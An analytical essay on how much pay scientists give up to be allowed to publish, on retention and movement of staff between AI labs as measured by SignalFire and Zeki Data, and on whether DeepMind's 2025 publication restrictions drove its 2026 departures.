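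The 2014 article extended the work to more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates. Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015) reports that the median candidate in the study would require an 18% higher salary to accept a job without publishing, while 24% would give up publishing for no extra pay. Among those most likely to look for industrial research jobs, over a third would do so. Sauermann and Roach also found some candidates who would not give up publishing at virtually any price.

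A candidate who wants $118,000 from a closed employer and $100,000 from an open one gives up about 15% of the closed salary. Stern's same-person estimates range from 13% to 24% of the closed salary. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on the size of the trade-off, although Stern estimated a gap in the pay that employers offered, while Sauermann and Roach estimated what the median person would ask for.

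The two studies are harder to reconcile on who receives the premium. Employers that bar publishing need to pay extra only if they run out of candidates who don't mind the secrecy. Fewer than one in ten of the job offers in Stern's data barred publishing, while about one in four of the doctoral candidates surveyed later would have accepted such a job at no extra pay. Based on those numbers, the premium in Stern's data should have been close to zero. Perhaps postdoctoral biologists cared more about publishing than doctoral candidates in general, or employers that barred publishing could not easily find the people who cared least. Those jobs may also have had drawbacks that Stern did not measure. With only about ten such offers, the result could also be due to chance.

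#### Ability and motives

Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, put a higher price on publishing. They also expected higher pay wherever they worked. An earlier paper on life scientists, *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011), concluded that abler scientists are no cheaper to hire than others if they may publish, and are more expensive if they may not. This is compatible with Stern's discount, which compares what a company that allows publishing offers a person with what a rival that doesn't would pay the same person.

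The extra pay researchers required to give up publishing also depended on why they wanted to publish. Those who cared about recognition from peers or contributing to society required more, and those who cared more about money required less. Among the life scientists, Sauermann and Roach found that people who valued publications mainly for their use in the job market asked for less than people who wanted to advance scientific knowledge, other things being equal. Money is a closer substitute for a better career than for a contribution to science. An employer could therefore get a career-minded researcher to give up publishing for fairly little extra pay, while a colleague with the same publication record but different motives might refuse.

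Sauermann and Roach argue that companies may have to offer scientists financial incentives to publish if they want the benefits of open science, because many applicants for industrial jobs will not accept lower wages for the chance to publish. Being allowed to publish would not by itself give those applicants a reason to write papers.

### Who prefers industry

People who want to work in companies differ from other scientists even before they are hired. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) surveyed over 400 science and engineering doctoral students. Those who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science, measured by factors such as their desire for independence, publishing and peer recognition. They cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in "downstream" work, which is closer to a finished product.

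This sorting reduces the extra pay companies need to offer in exchange for secrecy, because the people who mind secrecy most tend to stay in universities. The sorting may be weaker in AI, because companies train the largest models. Someone with a strong taste for science might join a company for its resources and still object to its publication rules. If so, AI labs would employ more people willing to give up a lot of pay to publish than the general surveys imply.

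Researchers who choose universities differ from those who choose companies, which also makes the pay gap between the two a poor measure of what publication is worth. In *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, Balsmeier and Pellens (2016) found that the gap shrank from 28% to 13% once they accounted for personal characteristics and for who chooses which sector. More than half of the raw gap reflected differences between the people. The remaining 13% covers every other difference between the sectors, including job security, teaching and choice of projects. They also question whether the relationship between science and pay is only negative.

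Low starting salaries can also exaggerate how much pay scientists give up over a career. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) found that basic scientists in universities start on lower pay than applied scientists, but their earnings rise faster. In industry, the two groups' earnings follow similar paths. Stern used starting salaries, so his university offers may overstate the long-run loss of pay. This is another reason to give more weight to his 13% estimate for non-academic jobs than to the 25% headline estimate.

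### Benefits in AI job advertisements

In *Pay and Beyond*, a much larger study of what employers advertise to AI specialists, Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026) analysed a random sample of almost ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. They counted an advertisement as an AI job if it mentioned at least one of 279 AI skills, so the category includes marketing and finance jobs as well as machine learning engineering jobs. They then searched the text for six benefits, which did not include publishing: remote work, parental leave, an inclusive culture, health and well-being programmes, paid leave and tuition assistance.

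Across the whole market, jobs that called for AI skills grew from between 1% and 1.5% of advertisements before late 2022 to nearly 3.5% at the end of 2025. By then they offered almost 30% more pay than other jobs with similar requirements in the same industry and state. They were also more likely to mention remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture, even after Castaneda and colleagues controlled for salary, education, experience and occupation. They were little or no more likely to mention paid leave or tuition assistance.

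At companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American companies, AI jobs stood out only for language about inclusive culture. AI jobs' advantage in remote work and parental leave was largest at smaller companies. Castaneda and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies may offer benefits to all staff and see no need to list them in each advertisement. They classify other companies by how many advertisements each posted in 2018, an awkward measure for AI start-ups such as Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

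Castaneda and colleagues tested whether benefits replace pay by measuring whether the AI pay premium was larger or smaller in jobs that offered each benefit. They call a smaller premium substitution. Before generative AI spread in late 2022, S&P 500 companies tended to pay higher AI premiums in jobs with benefits such as parental leave and tuition assistance, while smaller companies showed signs of substitution. Afterwards the two groups differed less, and remote work became the benefit most consistently linked to a smaller premium.

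Substitution here means that the pay premium for AI jobs is smaller when the work is remote, which can happen without AI specialists taking a pay cut to work from home. Suppose ordinary jobs pay $100,000 in an office and $105,000 remotely, while AI jobs pay $130,000 in an office and $132,000 remotely. The AI premium falls from 30% in the office to about 26% remotely, but the remote AI job still pays $2,000 more than the office one. Castaneda and colleagues warn against reading their estimates as direct trade-offs between pay and benefits.

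The advertisements also don't show how much of the pay reflects a job's features and how much reflects the quality of the person the employer hopes to hire. Productive companies can afford both high salaries and generous benefits, just as Stern's more able biologists could get both high salaries and permission to publish. Only about 36% of the advertisements gave a salary, and none showed the final offer after negotiation, which for a senior researcher at a frontier lab could be very different from anything advertised.

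### From biologists to AI researchers

None of these studies compares several job offers to the same AI researcher, so none directly estimates how much pay an AI researcher gives up to publish. The biology and doctoral studies make it likely that some AI researchers accept less pay to publish and that others would give up none. Their percentages are much weaker evidence of how much pay researchers give up at any particular lab.

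A doctoral candidate can say in a survey that publishing is worth $20,000 a year without having to give up the money, and may choose differently when faced with a real offer. Stern's offers avoid that problem, but they show the terms employers set, which may differ from what scientists would have accepted. The difference can be large, as with remote work in technology. Castaneda and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia in which American technology workers would have taken a 25% pay cut on average for remote or partly remote work. Yet companies often paid about the same for the remote and office versions of a job. AI researchers could likewise value publishing highly while labs that allow it pay as much as labs that do not.

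A choice between "publishing" and "no publishing" is also too simple for labs that disclose their work selectively. A useful survey would have to specify which topics researchers can publish on, how long publication is delayed and whether individuals are named. It should also ask separately about control of projects, because Stern found that permission to publish was hard to separate from the freedom to continue one's own research.

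Biology and computing also reward publication differently. A drug company can often patent a compound and then let its scientists write about it. An AI lab may find it harder to protect a training method that rivals could copy privately, so it may lose more by publishing. AI researchers who want only a reputation might also accept a ban on papers in return for the right to release code, which the biologists had less opportunity to do. If career motives matter more in AI than they did for Stern's biologists, the life-science survey implies that people would ask for a smaller premium at the start.

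Differences in pay make these estimates hardest to apply to AI labs. A 20% discount on the average salary offered to Stern's biologists was about $12,000 a year. On a package of $1 million a year, 20% would be $200,000, while the original dollar amount, doubled to $24,000 to allow for inflation, would be only about 2.5%. Stern's model supports the larger figure because it assumes that the value of publishing rises with ability. People who already have plenty of money may also be willing to give up more of it for work they like. But very high pay may attract people who care most about money, and in the doctoral survey such people were willing to give up less pay to publish.

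An AI lab's offer is hard to value when it includes equity. Stern measured the discount in salary and, for stock options, recorded only whether an offer included them. An open lab might offer $400,000 in salary and shares it values at $600,000 a year, while a closed lab offers the same salary and shares it values at $800,000. A researcher who chose the open lab in order to publish would give up no salary but about 17% of total pay. If the researcher expects the closed lab's shares to be worth a quarter less than the lab claims, the discount disappears. A study of such offers would need to record how candidates valued the shares as well as the figures in the contracts.

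A similar study of AI job offers would need many more offers than Stern had. With 123 salaries, his simplest estimate comparing offers to the same person had a standard error of 0.11. Reliably detecting a 5% pay discount for being allowed to publish would require a standard error of about 0.025. If AI offers varied as much as the biologists' did and as small a share barred publishing, that would take roughly 19 times as many offers, or about 2,400. A more even mix of offers that allow and bar publishing would reduce that number considerably. But so few labs train leading models that researchers might need offers from several years, during which pay and publication rules could change.

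## Retention and movement between labs, and how they are measured

Job offers to AI researchers are mostly private, but many researchers list their employers on public profiles. Two firms have used such information to compare how well labs keep their staff. SignalFire, an American venture investor, reported in 2025 that Anthropic and DeepMind kept more of their recruits for two years than OpenAI and Meta did. Zeki Data, a British data company, reported in 2026 that Anthropic hired 22 technical staff for each one who left, while DeepMind hired about two. Both sets of figures suggest that people leave Anthropic less often than OpenAI, but they are much weaker evidence for the same comparison with DeepMind.

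### Two-year retention in SignalFire's data

In its *State of Tech Talent Report*, published in May 2025, SignalFire (2025) took employment dates from people's own LinkedIn profiles and calculated what share of each company's recruits were still there at the end of their second year. If a company loses the same share of a group every year, the two-year rate converts to a yearly one as follows:

yearly loss = 1 − √(two-year retention rate)

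| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

Journalists have disagreed about whom these figures cover. SignalFire counted "employees hired at least 2 years ago", meaning people who had joined by about May 2023. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, gives the hiring dates as 2021 to early 2023, which fits. But Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, applies the 80% to employees "hired over the last two years". That cannot be right, because someone who joined six months before the report could not have completed a second year. Nolan's version would describe people who joined during the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but many of the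 people SignalFire followed had chosen their employer before then.

SignalFire's retention rates cover all employees with LinkedIn profiles, including sales and office staff. They exclude newer labs such as xAI and DeepSeek, which had not operated throughout the study period, 2023 and 2024. SignalFire could not separate Meta's AI researchers from the rest of the company because Meta AI has no LinkedIn page. The rates also do not distinguish dismissals from resignations, and Meta made large layoffs in late 2022 and 2023. Meta's 64% retention rate is therefore poor evidence of how many of its AI researchers wanted to leave.

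SignalFire published these figures before Meta's recruiting drive of summer 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg personally made offers to researchers at rival labs. SignalFire (2026) published a new edition in June 2026, about technology companies becoming leaner and more technical, but writers were still citing the 2025 rates that month. The Pixel Pioneers' *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) used them to call Anthropic's retention the highest of all AI labs, although SignalFire had compared only a few.

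### How far chance could explain the gaps

Anthropic was small when most of these people joined, with 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 late that year, according to The Information. If SignalFire's group contained about 85 people, 80% retention means 68 stayed and 17 left. Two more departures would have lowered the rate to just under 78%, about the same as DeepMind's.

The usual formula for the 95% margin of error on a percentage shows how much such a rate could vary by chance:

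margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the retention rate and n is the number of people. With p at 0.8 and n at 85, the margin is about 8.5 percentage points, so the range is roughly 71.5% to 88.5%. DeepMind's 78% is well inside that range. The group's true size is uncertain. It would also include people who had joined and left before 2023, but would miss anyone without a LinkedIn profile. Even with 200 people, the margin would be about 5.5 points, still far more than the two-point gap.

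The margin gives a rough idea of how different the rate might have been if the same lab had gone through the same two years again. It is useful even though SignalFire tried to count everyone rather than take a sample, because individual decisions to leave also depend on luck, such as a partner's new job or a call from a recruiter in a bad week.

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to explain by chance. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023. If the group measured at OpenAI was about that size, the 13-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so Anthropic probably kept a larger share of its early recruits. That doesn't show Anthropic was a better employer for the same kind of person, because its first employees may have been unusually committed from the start. They had chosen a small, little-known company founded by people who had left OpenAI.

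They are also a tiny part of the company today. By September 2026 Anthropic had more than 60 times as many employees as at the start of 2023. Recent recruits joined a famous company with a much higher share price, and nobody can yet calculate a two-year retention rate for most of them.

### Moves between pairs of labs

SignalFire also counted moves in each direction between pairs of labs. It reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

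SignalFire does not specify whether "more likely" means that eight engineers moved to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI, or that an individual OpenAI engineer was eight times as likely to move as an individual Anthropic engineer. If it compared raw numbers of moves, part of the gap comes from the labs' sizes, because a larger lab has more people who can leave.

Early headcounts suggest how large this effect might be. OpenAI had about 4.4 times as many employees as Anthropic in early 2023 and about 2.6 times as many late that year. If everyone at both companies had been equally likely to switch, moves to Anthropic would have outnumbered moves to OpenAI by the same ratios. A raw ratio of 8 to 1 would then mean that an OpenAI employee was only 1.8 to 3.1 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic employee. The correction for DeepMind might be larger. SignalFire itself expected some of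 the imbalance, describing Anthropic as "the hot new startup" and DeepMind's team as larger and "ripe for movement".

How fast a lab hires also affects these flows. A lab that triples its staff in a year has far more openings than one that grows by a quarter, so it will attract more people from every rival even if researchers like the two labs equally. Ratios can also depend on a few people. If 16 engineers had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and two had moved back, a third returning engineer would have cut the ratio from 8:1 to about 5:1.

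SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to its culture, its researchers' autonomy, flexible working and Claude's popularity with developers. These explanations may be correct, but they can't be tested with employment dates from LinkedIn.

### Arrivals and departures in Zeki's data

Zeki's analysis is newer and covers a more relevant group. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to follow 20,900 people at ten companies. All held research or advanced engineering jobs, with titles such as research scientist, research engineer, applied scientist and member of technical staff. Zeki left out managers, executives, interns, customer-facing staff and non-technical staff.

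Its main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people hired divided by the number who left in the same period. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio was roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

The two DeepMind figures may exaggerate its decline. Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind in April 2023. If Zeki counted Brain researchers as arrivals when they changed their profiles, this would have raised the ratio in the quarter Zeki uses as its starting point. The third quarter of 2026 had at least a month left when Zeki compiled its data, so the latest figure covers only a few weeks, just after several well-known researchers had left.

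Slower hiring could also explain much of the fall. Suppose DeepMind had lost 5% of its technical staff every year. While it was growing by 55% a year, it would have hired 12 people for every one who left. If growth then slowed to 5%, the ratio would have dropped to 2, even though staff were no more likely to leave.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, including to start-ups founded by former colleagues. These shares do not show how many people left. If DeepMind lost 10% of its technical staff that year, about 2.5% of its technical staff went to Anthropic, compared with about 5% if it lost 20%.

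Zeki also compared the specialisms of people who joined and left DeepMind. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2% of leavers but 15.6% of joiners, so the new recruits were less concentrated in these fields than the people who left. DeepMind may still have gained specialists overall, although Nolan calls the difference a net loss. If it hired 200 people while 100 left, for example, about 31 specialists would have arrived and 19 left. DeepMind would have lost specialists only if it hired fewer than about 1.23 people for each one who left.

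### Turning ratios into departure rates

A high arrivals-to-departures ratio can come from low departures or fast hiring. For example, suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 technical staff and lose 100 of them. If one grows by 150%, it has to hire 1,600 people, and its ratio is 16. If the other grows by 10%, it hires 200, and its ratio is 2. The first lab appears to be eight times better at keeping staff, even though staff are equally likely to leave either lab.

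SignalFire recognised part of this problem. It cautioned against expecting established companies such as Meta and Google to grow as fast as young ones, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*.

The growth rate makes it possible to separate hiring from departures. Growth is arrivals minus departures, divided by the headcount at the start of the period. Arrivals equal the ratio multiplied by departures, so:

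growth = (ratio × departures − departures) / starting headcount

Departures divided by starting headcount is the departure rate, which gives:

departure rate = growth / (ratio − 1)

In the example, this is 1.5 / 15 for the fast-growing lab and 0.1 / 1 for the slow-growing one, or 10% for both.

Zeki found that technical headcount had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. Putting the labs' growth rates into the formula gives these results:

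| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth | Implied departure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | about 27%, very uncertain |

On this measure, OpenAI lost technical staff at about three times Anthropic's rate, a smaller gap than the one between their ratios of 22 and 5.7. Nolan gives no growth rate for Meta, so its ratio of 3 can't be converted the same way.

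The ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI cover 2025 alone, while the growth rates appear to be averages over several years, and this mismatch could distort the results. OpenAI's departure rate would have been as low as Anthropic's 7% only if its technical staff had grown by just 34% or so in 2025. This seems unlikely, because OpenAI's total headcount rose from 770 in late 2023 to about 4,500 in March 2026, roughly doubling each year on average. The finding that Anthropic had a lower departure rate than OpenAI is therefore fairly robust, although the exact rates are uncertain.

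DeepMind's estimate is much less reliable. It combines a long-run growth rate with a ratio from part of one quarter, and small changes in the ratio affect the result much more when the ratio is close to 1. Zeki gives the ratio as "roughly 2-to-1", but a ratio of 2.2 would mean a departure rate of 22%, and 1.8 would mean 34%. If DeepMind was growing by only 10% a year in the summer of 2026, a ratio of 2 would mean a departure rate of 10%. Zeki's published figures are therefore not enough to determine whether DeepMind loses a larger share of its staff than OpenAI.

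### New recruits and unvested shares

The implied rates don't closely match SignalFire's, even after allowing for differences in how the two firms count. The formula divides departures by headcount at the start of the year. At a lab that more than doubles, some of the people who leave will have joined during the year, so the calculated rate is higher than a typical employee's risk of leaving. If growth were steady, average headcount would be about 1.6 times starting headcount at Anthropic and 1.4 times at OpenAI. Dividing by average headcount reduces the rates to about 4% at Anthropic and 14% at OpenAI, compared with the yearly losses of 11% and 18% implied by SignalFire's figures.

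Part of the difference may come from how long staff have been in their jobs. New recruits have often just moved house or turned down other offers, and most of their shares have not yet vested. Suppose that at every lab 4% of recruits leave in their first year and 17% of those remaining leave in each later year. About 80% would still be there after two years, the rate SignalFire found for Anthropic. A lab with 70% of its staff in their first year would lose about 8% of its staff annually, while an older lab with 20% in their first year would lose about 14%.

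Fast growth therefore improves Anthropic's figures in two ways. It raises the number of arrivals per departure, and it increases the share of recent hires, who are the least likely to leave. The formula corrects only for the extra arrivals. If Anthropic's growth slows, its departure rate may rise simply because the average employee has been there longer.

The median length of service is even less sensitive to departures. If nobody left Anthropic, its fast hiring would still give it a median of about eight and a half months, close to the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate of nine. If 20% of staff left each year, at the same rate however long they had been there, the median would be about seven months. Uneven hiring from month to month could easily hide a difference that small.

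Employees who joined at different times may also have different financial reasons to stay. According to EconoTimes, Kedrosky thinks earlier recruits may hold stock while newer ones have stock at much higher prices. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after both firms had collected their data. That day, Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that the listing would make many employees millionaires and asked what it would mean for the company. Anyone who stayed until the listing because their shares had not vested or could not be sold would have counted as retained in every figure given here.

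### Gaps in public profiles

Public profiles record a move only when someone updates them. Jackson mentions two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta in 2025 without changing their profiles. A few missing departures can greatly inflate a high ratio of arrivals to departures. If Zeki recorded 220 arrivals and 10 departures at a lab, the ratio would be 22. Including five unposted departures would lower it to about 15. Missing arrivals would make the ratio too low, but a few would barely change it because there are so many more arrivals than departures.

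Non-competes can further delay when departures appear in the data. In 2025 Nolan reported that DeepMind was enforcing non-competes of six to 12 months on some AI researchers, who received their normal salaries while they waited to join a rival. Their profiles may have continued to list them as DeepMind employees. In the extreme case where every DeepMind recruit had a six-month non-compete and updated their profile only when it ended, SignalFire's 78% retention figure would cover only resignations in the first 18 months, and the yearly loss would be about 15% instead of 12%. The real correction would be smaller because only some researchers had non-competes, but even a small one matters when the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is two points.

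Differences in job titles may also affect Zeki's comparison, because it excludes managers. A senior researcher at Google whose title changes to "research manager" might drop out of the count, while someone doing the same job at Anthropic might remain a "member of technical staff". Moves within a parent company cause a similar problem. Some DeepMind scientists have left for Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that also belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, so DeepMind lost them but Alphabet did not.

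Author lists of famous papers avoid some of these problems, because anyone can look up each person by name. Zeki counted 29 named authors on the paper that introduced AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and found that 13 had since left DeepMind. The paper came out in 2021, so that is about 11% a year, close to the 12% that SignalFire's data implied for DeepMind as a whole, although Nolan describes the team's losses as heavy. Only three of the 14 people named on Meta's 2023 Llama paper were still at the company in August 2025, according to Jackson, a loss of about 46% a year.

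Neither team is typical of its company, because a famous paper brings its authors more job offers than their colleagues get. A team of 14 is also too small to support a precise departure rate. Even so, the two papers show why a count of departures needs a time period. The Llama team lost 11 people and the other team lost 13, but the Llama team was half the size and its departures took half the time.

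Both firms that compiled these figures also have commercial reasons to publish striking results, which is a reason to distrust their emphasis more than their numbers. SignalFire manages about $3 billion and uses the same database, which it says tracks over 650 million people, to help the companies it invests in hire. It advertises that service in its report, and in January 2026 it presented Anthropic's 80% rate as a model for start-ups. Zeki's business is supplying data, and it shared its analysis exclusively with *Fortune*. A clear ranking attracts more attention than overlapping margins of error. In its report's heading, for example, SignalFire refers to Anthropic's "80% retention dominance", although DeepMind was only two points behind.

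### Anthropic's own figures

A company's payroll records would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with American regulators on 26 October before selling shares to the public, is the most authoritative source for the company's size. EconoTimes reported headcounts from the filing but no turnover rate.

Headcount alone doesn't show how many people left. Anthropic had about 4,360 more employees at the end of September 2026 than at the end of 2024. If the whole company had matched Zeki's ratio of 22 hires per departure for technical staff, it would have hired about 4,570 people and lost about 210 over those 21 months. With a ratio of 2, it would have reached the same headcount in the filing by hiring about 8,720 and losing about 4,360.

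In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior jobs had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as it made more use of AI agents. The study's key findings do not include a departure rate, but this shift complicates comparisons of retention between recruits from different years. Experienced engineers may get more outside offers than beginners, but they may also have families or specialised work that make them less willing to move. A difference in retention between 2022 and 2026 recruits could therefore reflect the kind of people Anthropic hired as well as how it treated them.

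Comparing labs fairly would require the start and end dates of everyone each lab hired into similar jobs in the same months. The records would have to separate resignations from dismissals and show when each person gave notice, so that a year on a paid non-compete was not counted as service. Comparing people after the same length of time in the job would then remove the effect of fast hiring. Labs already hold this information and could publish it as percentages without naming anyone.

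## What happened when labs restricted publication

Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules by April 2025, and in 2026 it lost several of its best-known researchers. The rules probably drove away some research-minded staff, since the median doctoral candidate surveyed by Sauermann and Roach wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing. But there is little evidence that the rules drove out the best-known researchers. Those who publicly explained why they left mostly gave other reasons, and DeepMind was also moving people onto Gemini in those years while rivals offered them large sums.

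### DeepMind's review and embargo

The Financial Times reported DeepMind's new publication rules in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The scientists described stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that researchers needed several approvals before publishing and that some papers had to wait six months. The embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

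According to the researchers, DeepMind also held back unflattering results. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* lists work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

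A six-month wait to publish can be costly in a field that gives most of the credit to whoever publishes first. Suppose a researcher expects a paper to bring $100,000 in later pay and discounts future money at 10% a year. The delay alone costs about $5,000. If there is also a 30% chance that another lab will publish the same idea first and take all the credit, the expected loss rises to about $33,000. If a reviewer rejects the paper outright, the researcher loses the full $100,000. Someone building a reputation therefore has more reason to worry about rejection or losing the race than about the delay itself.

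Google had begun restricting publication well before April 2025. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told staff to hold off sharing their work with outsiders, according to a Washington Post article quoted on the technology forum Slashdot (2023). DeepMind was a separate lab until Google merged its Brain research group into it two months later. Many of the researchers affected by the 2025 rules had probably worked under some restriction for two years, so it is hard to choose a "before" period for any comparison.

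### The turn towards Gemini

DeepMind changed what its researchers worked on as well as what they could publish. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former engineer told Nolan, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that over the previous year DeepMind had reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures. Some moved to Gemini projects, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs.

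Google reorganised DeepMind's leadership on 5 August 2026. Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He told staff that his main focus was a clear path to delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Three DeepMind engineers interviewed in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) saw the reorganisation as a shift of power from London to Google's Californian headquarters. Google disputed that and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

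If the reorganisation moved a scientist from proteins to Gemini, the scientist would lose the choice of project and also come under the embargo, because Gemini is in the one field where DeepMind delays papers. If the scientist then resigned, it would be hard to tell which loss mattered more. Stern had the same problem with his biologists.

### The 2026 departures and their stated reasons

David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, left DeepMind in early 2026 after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing breakthroughs. Two other long-serving DeepMind researchers, Wojciech Czarnecki and Lasse Espeholt, had joined him by September.

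Silver's choice of project suggests a disagreement about research direction. In April 2025, the month of the embargo report, he and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI should learn mainly from its own experience instead of human data. DeepMind's rules did not stop him from publishing it, but an essay reveals far less than a training method. He also stayed on good enough terms with Google to choose its cloud service for his company's computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

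In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed Jumper. Nolan explains these moves through colleagues' general comments about DeepMind and includes no statement from the four who left. Shazeer had also left Google in 2021, after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. He wanted the public to be able to use it, and a looser policy on publishing papers would not have allowed that.

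Dean's departure in August is the best documented. He left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Axios reported that Dean told the New York Times that, outside a public company, the founders might make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interests. He told Wired that the idea had come together only in recent weeks, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*. Dean's launch announcement, which Jacobs reproduces in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, describes the company's goals, investors and hiring plans but not its policy on publishing papers.

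Publishing limits are unlikely to have made Dean leave, since he announced Google's 2023 restriction himself. According to The Week's *Google* (2026), the New York Times reporter Cade Metz attributed Dean's exit to plentiful venture funding and the chance to run his own company. Vinyals explained his own departure in a farewell note, quoted in Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026), saying that the person who had brought him to Google 13 years earlier was now "challenging me to take the next leap".

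Public farewells may leave out complaints, especially at DeepMind. Many of its London staff signed contracts with a non-disparagement clause, which bars them from criticising the company. Dozens of employees discussed the clause, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. One told the Washington Post that it was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. Google says that it has changed the contracts for new staff and does not apply the restriction to former employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). People who hope to work with Google again, or who have taken its money as Discovery Loop has, would also have reason to leave politely.

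### Whether the rules caused the losses

Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind's balance of arrivals and departures worsened as the lab tightened its publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the new reviews had contributed to some departures, and a former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish would kill a researcher's career.

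The timing of departures from DeepMind is weak evidence on whether the embargo caused them. Zeki gives the company's ratio of arrivals to departures only for 2023 and 2026, so we can't tell whether it dropped suddenly in early 2025 or fell steadily. The commercial race after ChatGPT would explain a steady fall better than the embargo would. The best-known exits came more than a year after the embargo was reported, but it could still have contributed to them. People may wait for shares to vest or a project to finish, and DeepMind's non-competes can further delay a move to a rival.

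DeepMind's share of hiring has also fallen. According to Zeki, it made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% three years later. If hiring in the region grew by 23% a year, Zeki's figure for the whole sector, DeepMind was hiring about 29% fewer people there at the end of that period than at the start. Zeki names Mistral AI, a French company known for its open-weight models, and Anthropic as the main beneficiaries. Some recruits may well have chosen Mistral for its openness, but openness doesn't explain why others chose Anthropic.

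The destinations of DeepMind's leavers raise the same doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI took 39% of them in the year to August 2026, and both withhold the methods behind their models. Most people who value publishing for its own sake would probably avoid such labs. But some of the 39% may have joined teams that publish, such as Anthropic's interpretability team, which a table of company names cannot show. Data on where leavers went before 2025 would also help. A rise in the share going to universities or more open companies after the rules changed would support Hurd's explanation, even if most leavers still went to closed labs.

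Hurd sees another sign in the number of research-minded people who left to set up companies with friends. Founders can choose their own projects, but they don't necessarily publish more. In *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024), Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, says publishing papers makes sense for a start-up only once it is profitable. People were also leaving DeepMind to start companies before the Financial Times report, including Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, who founded Reflection AI in 2024.

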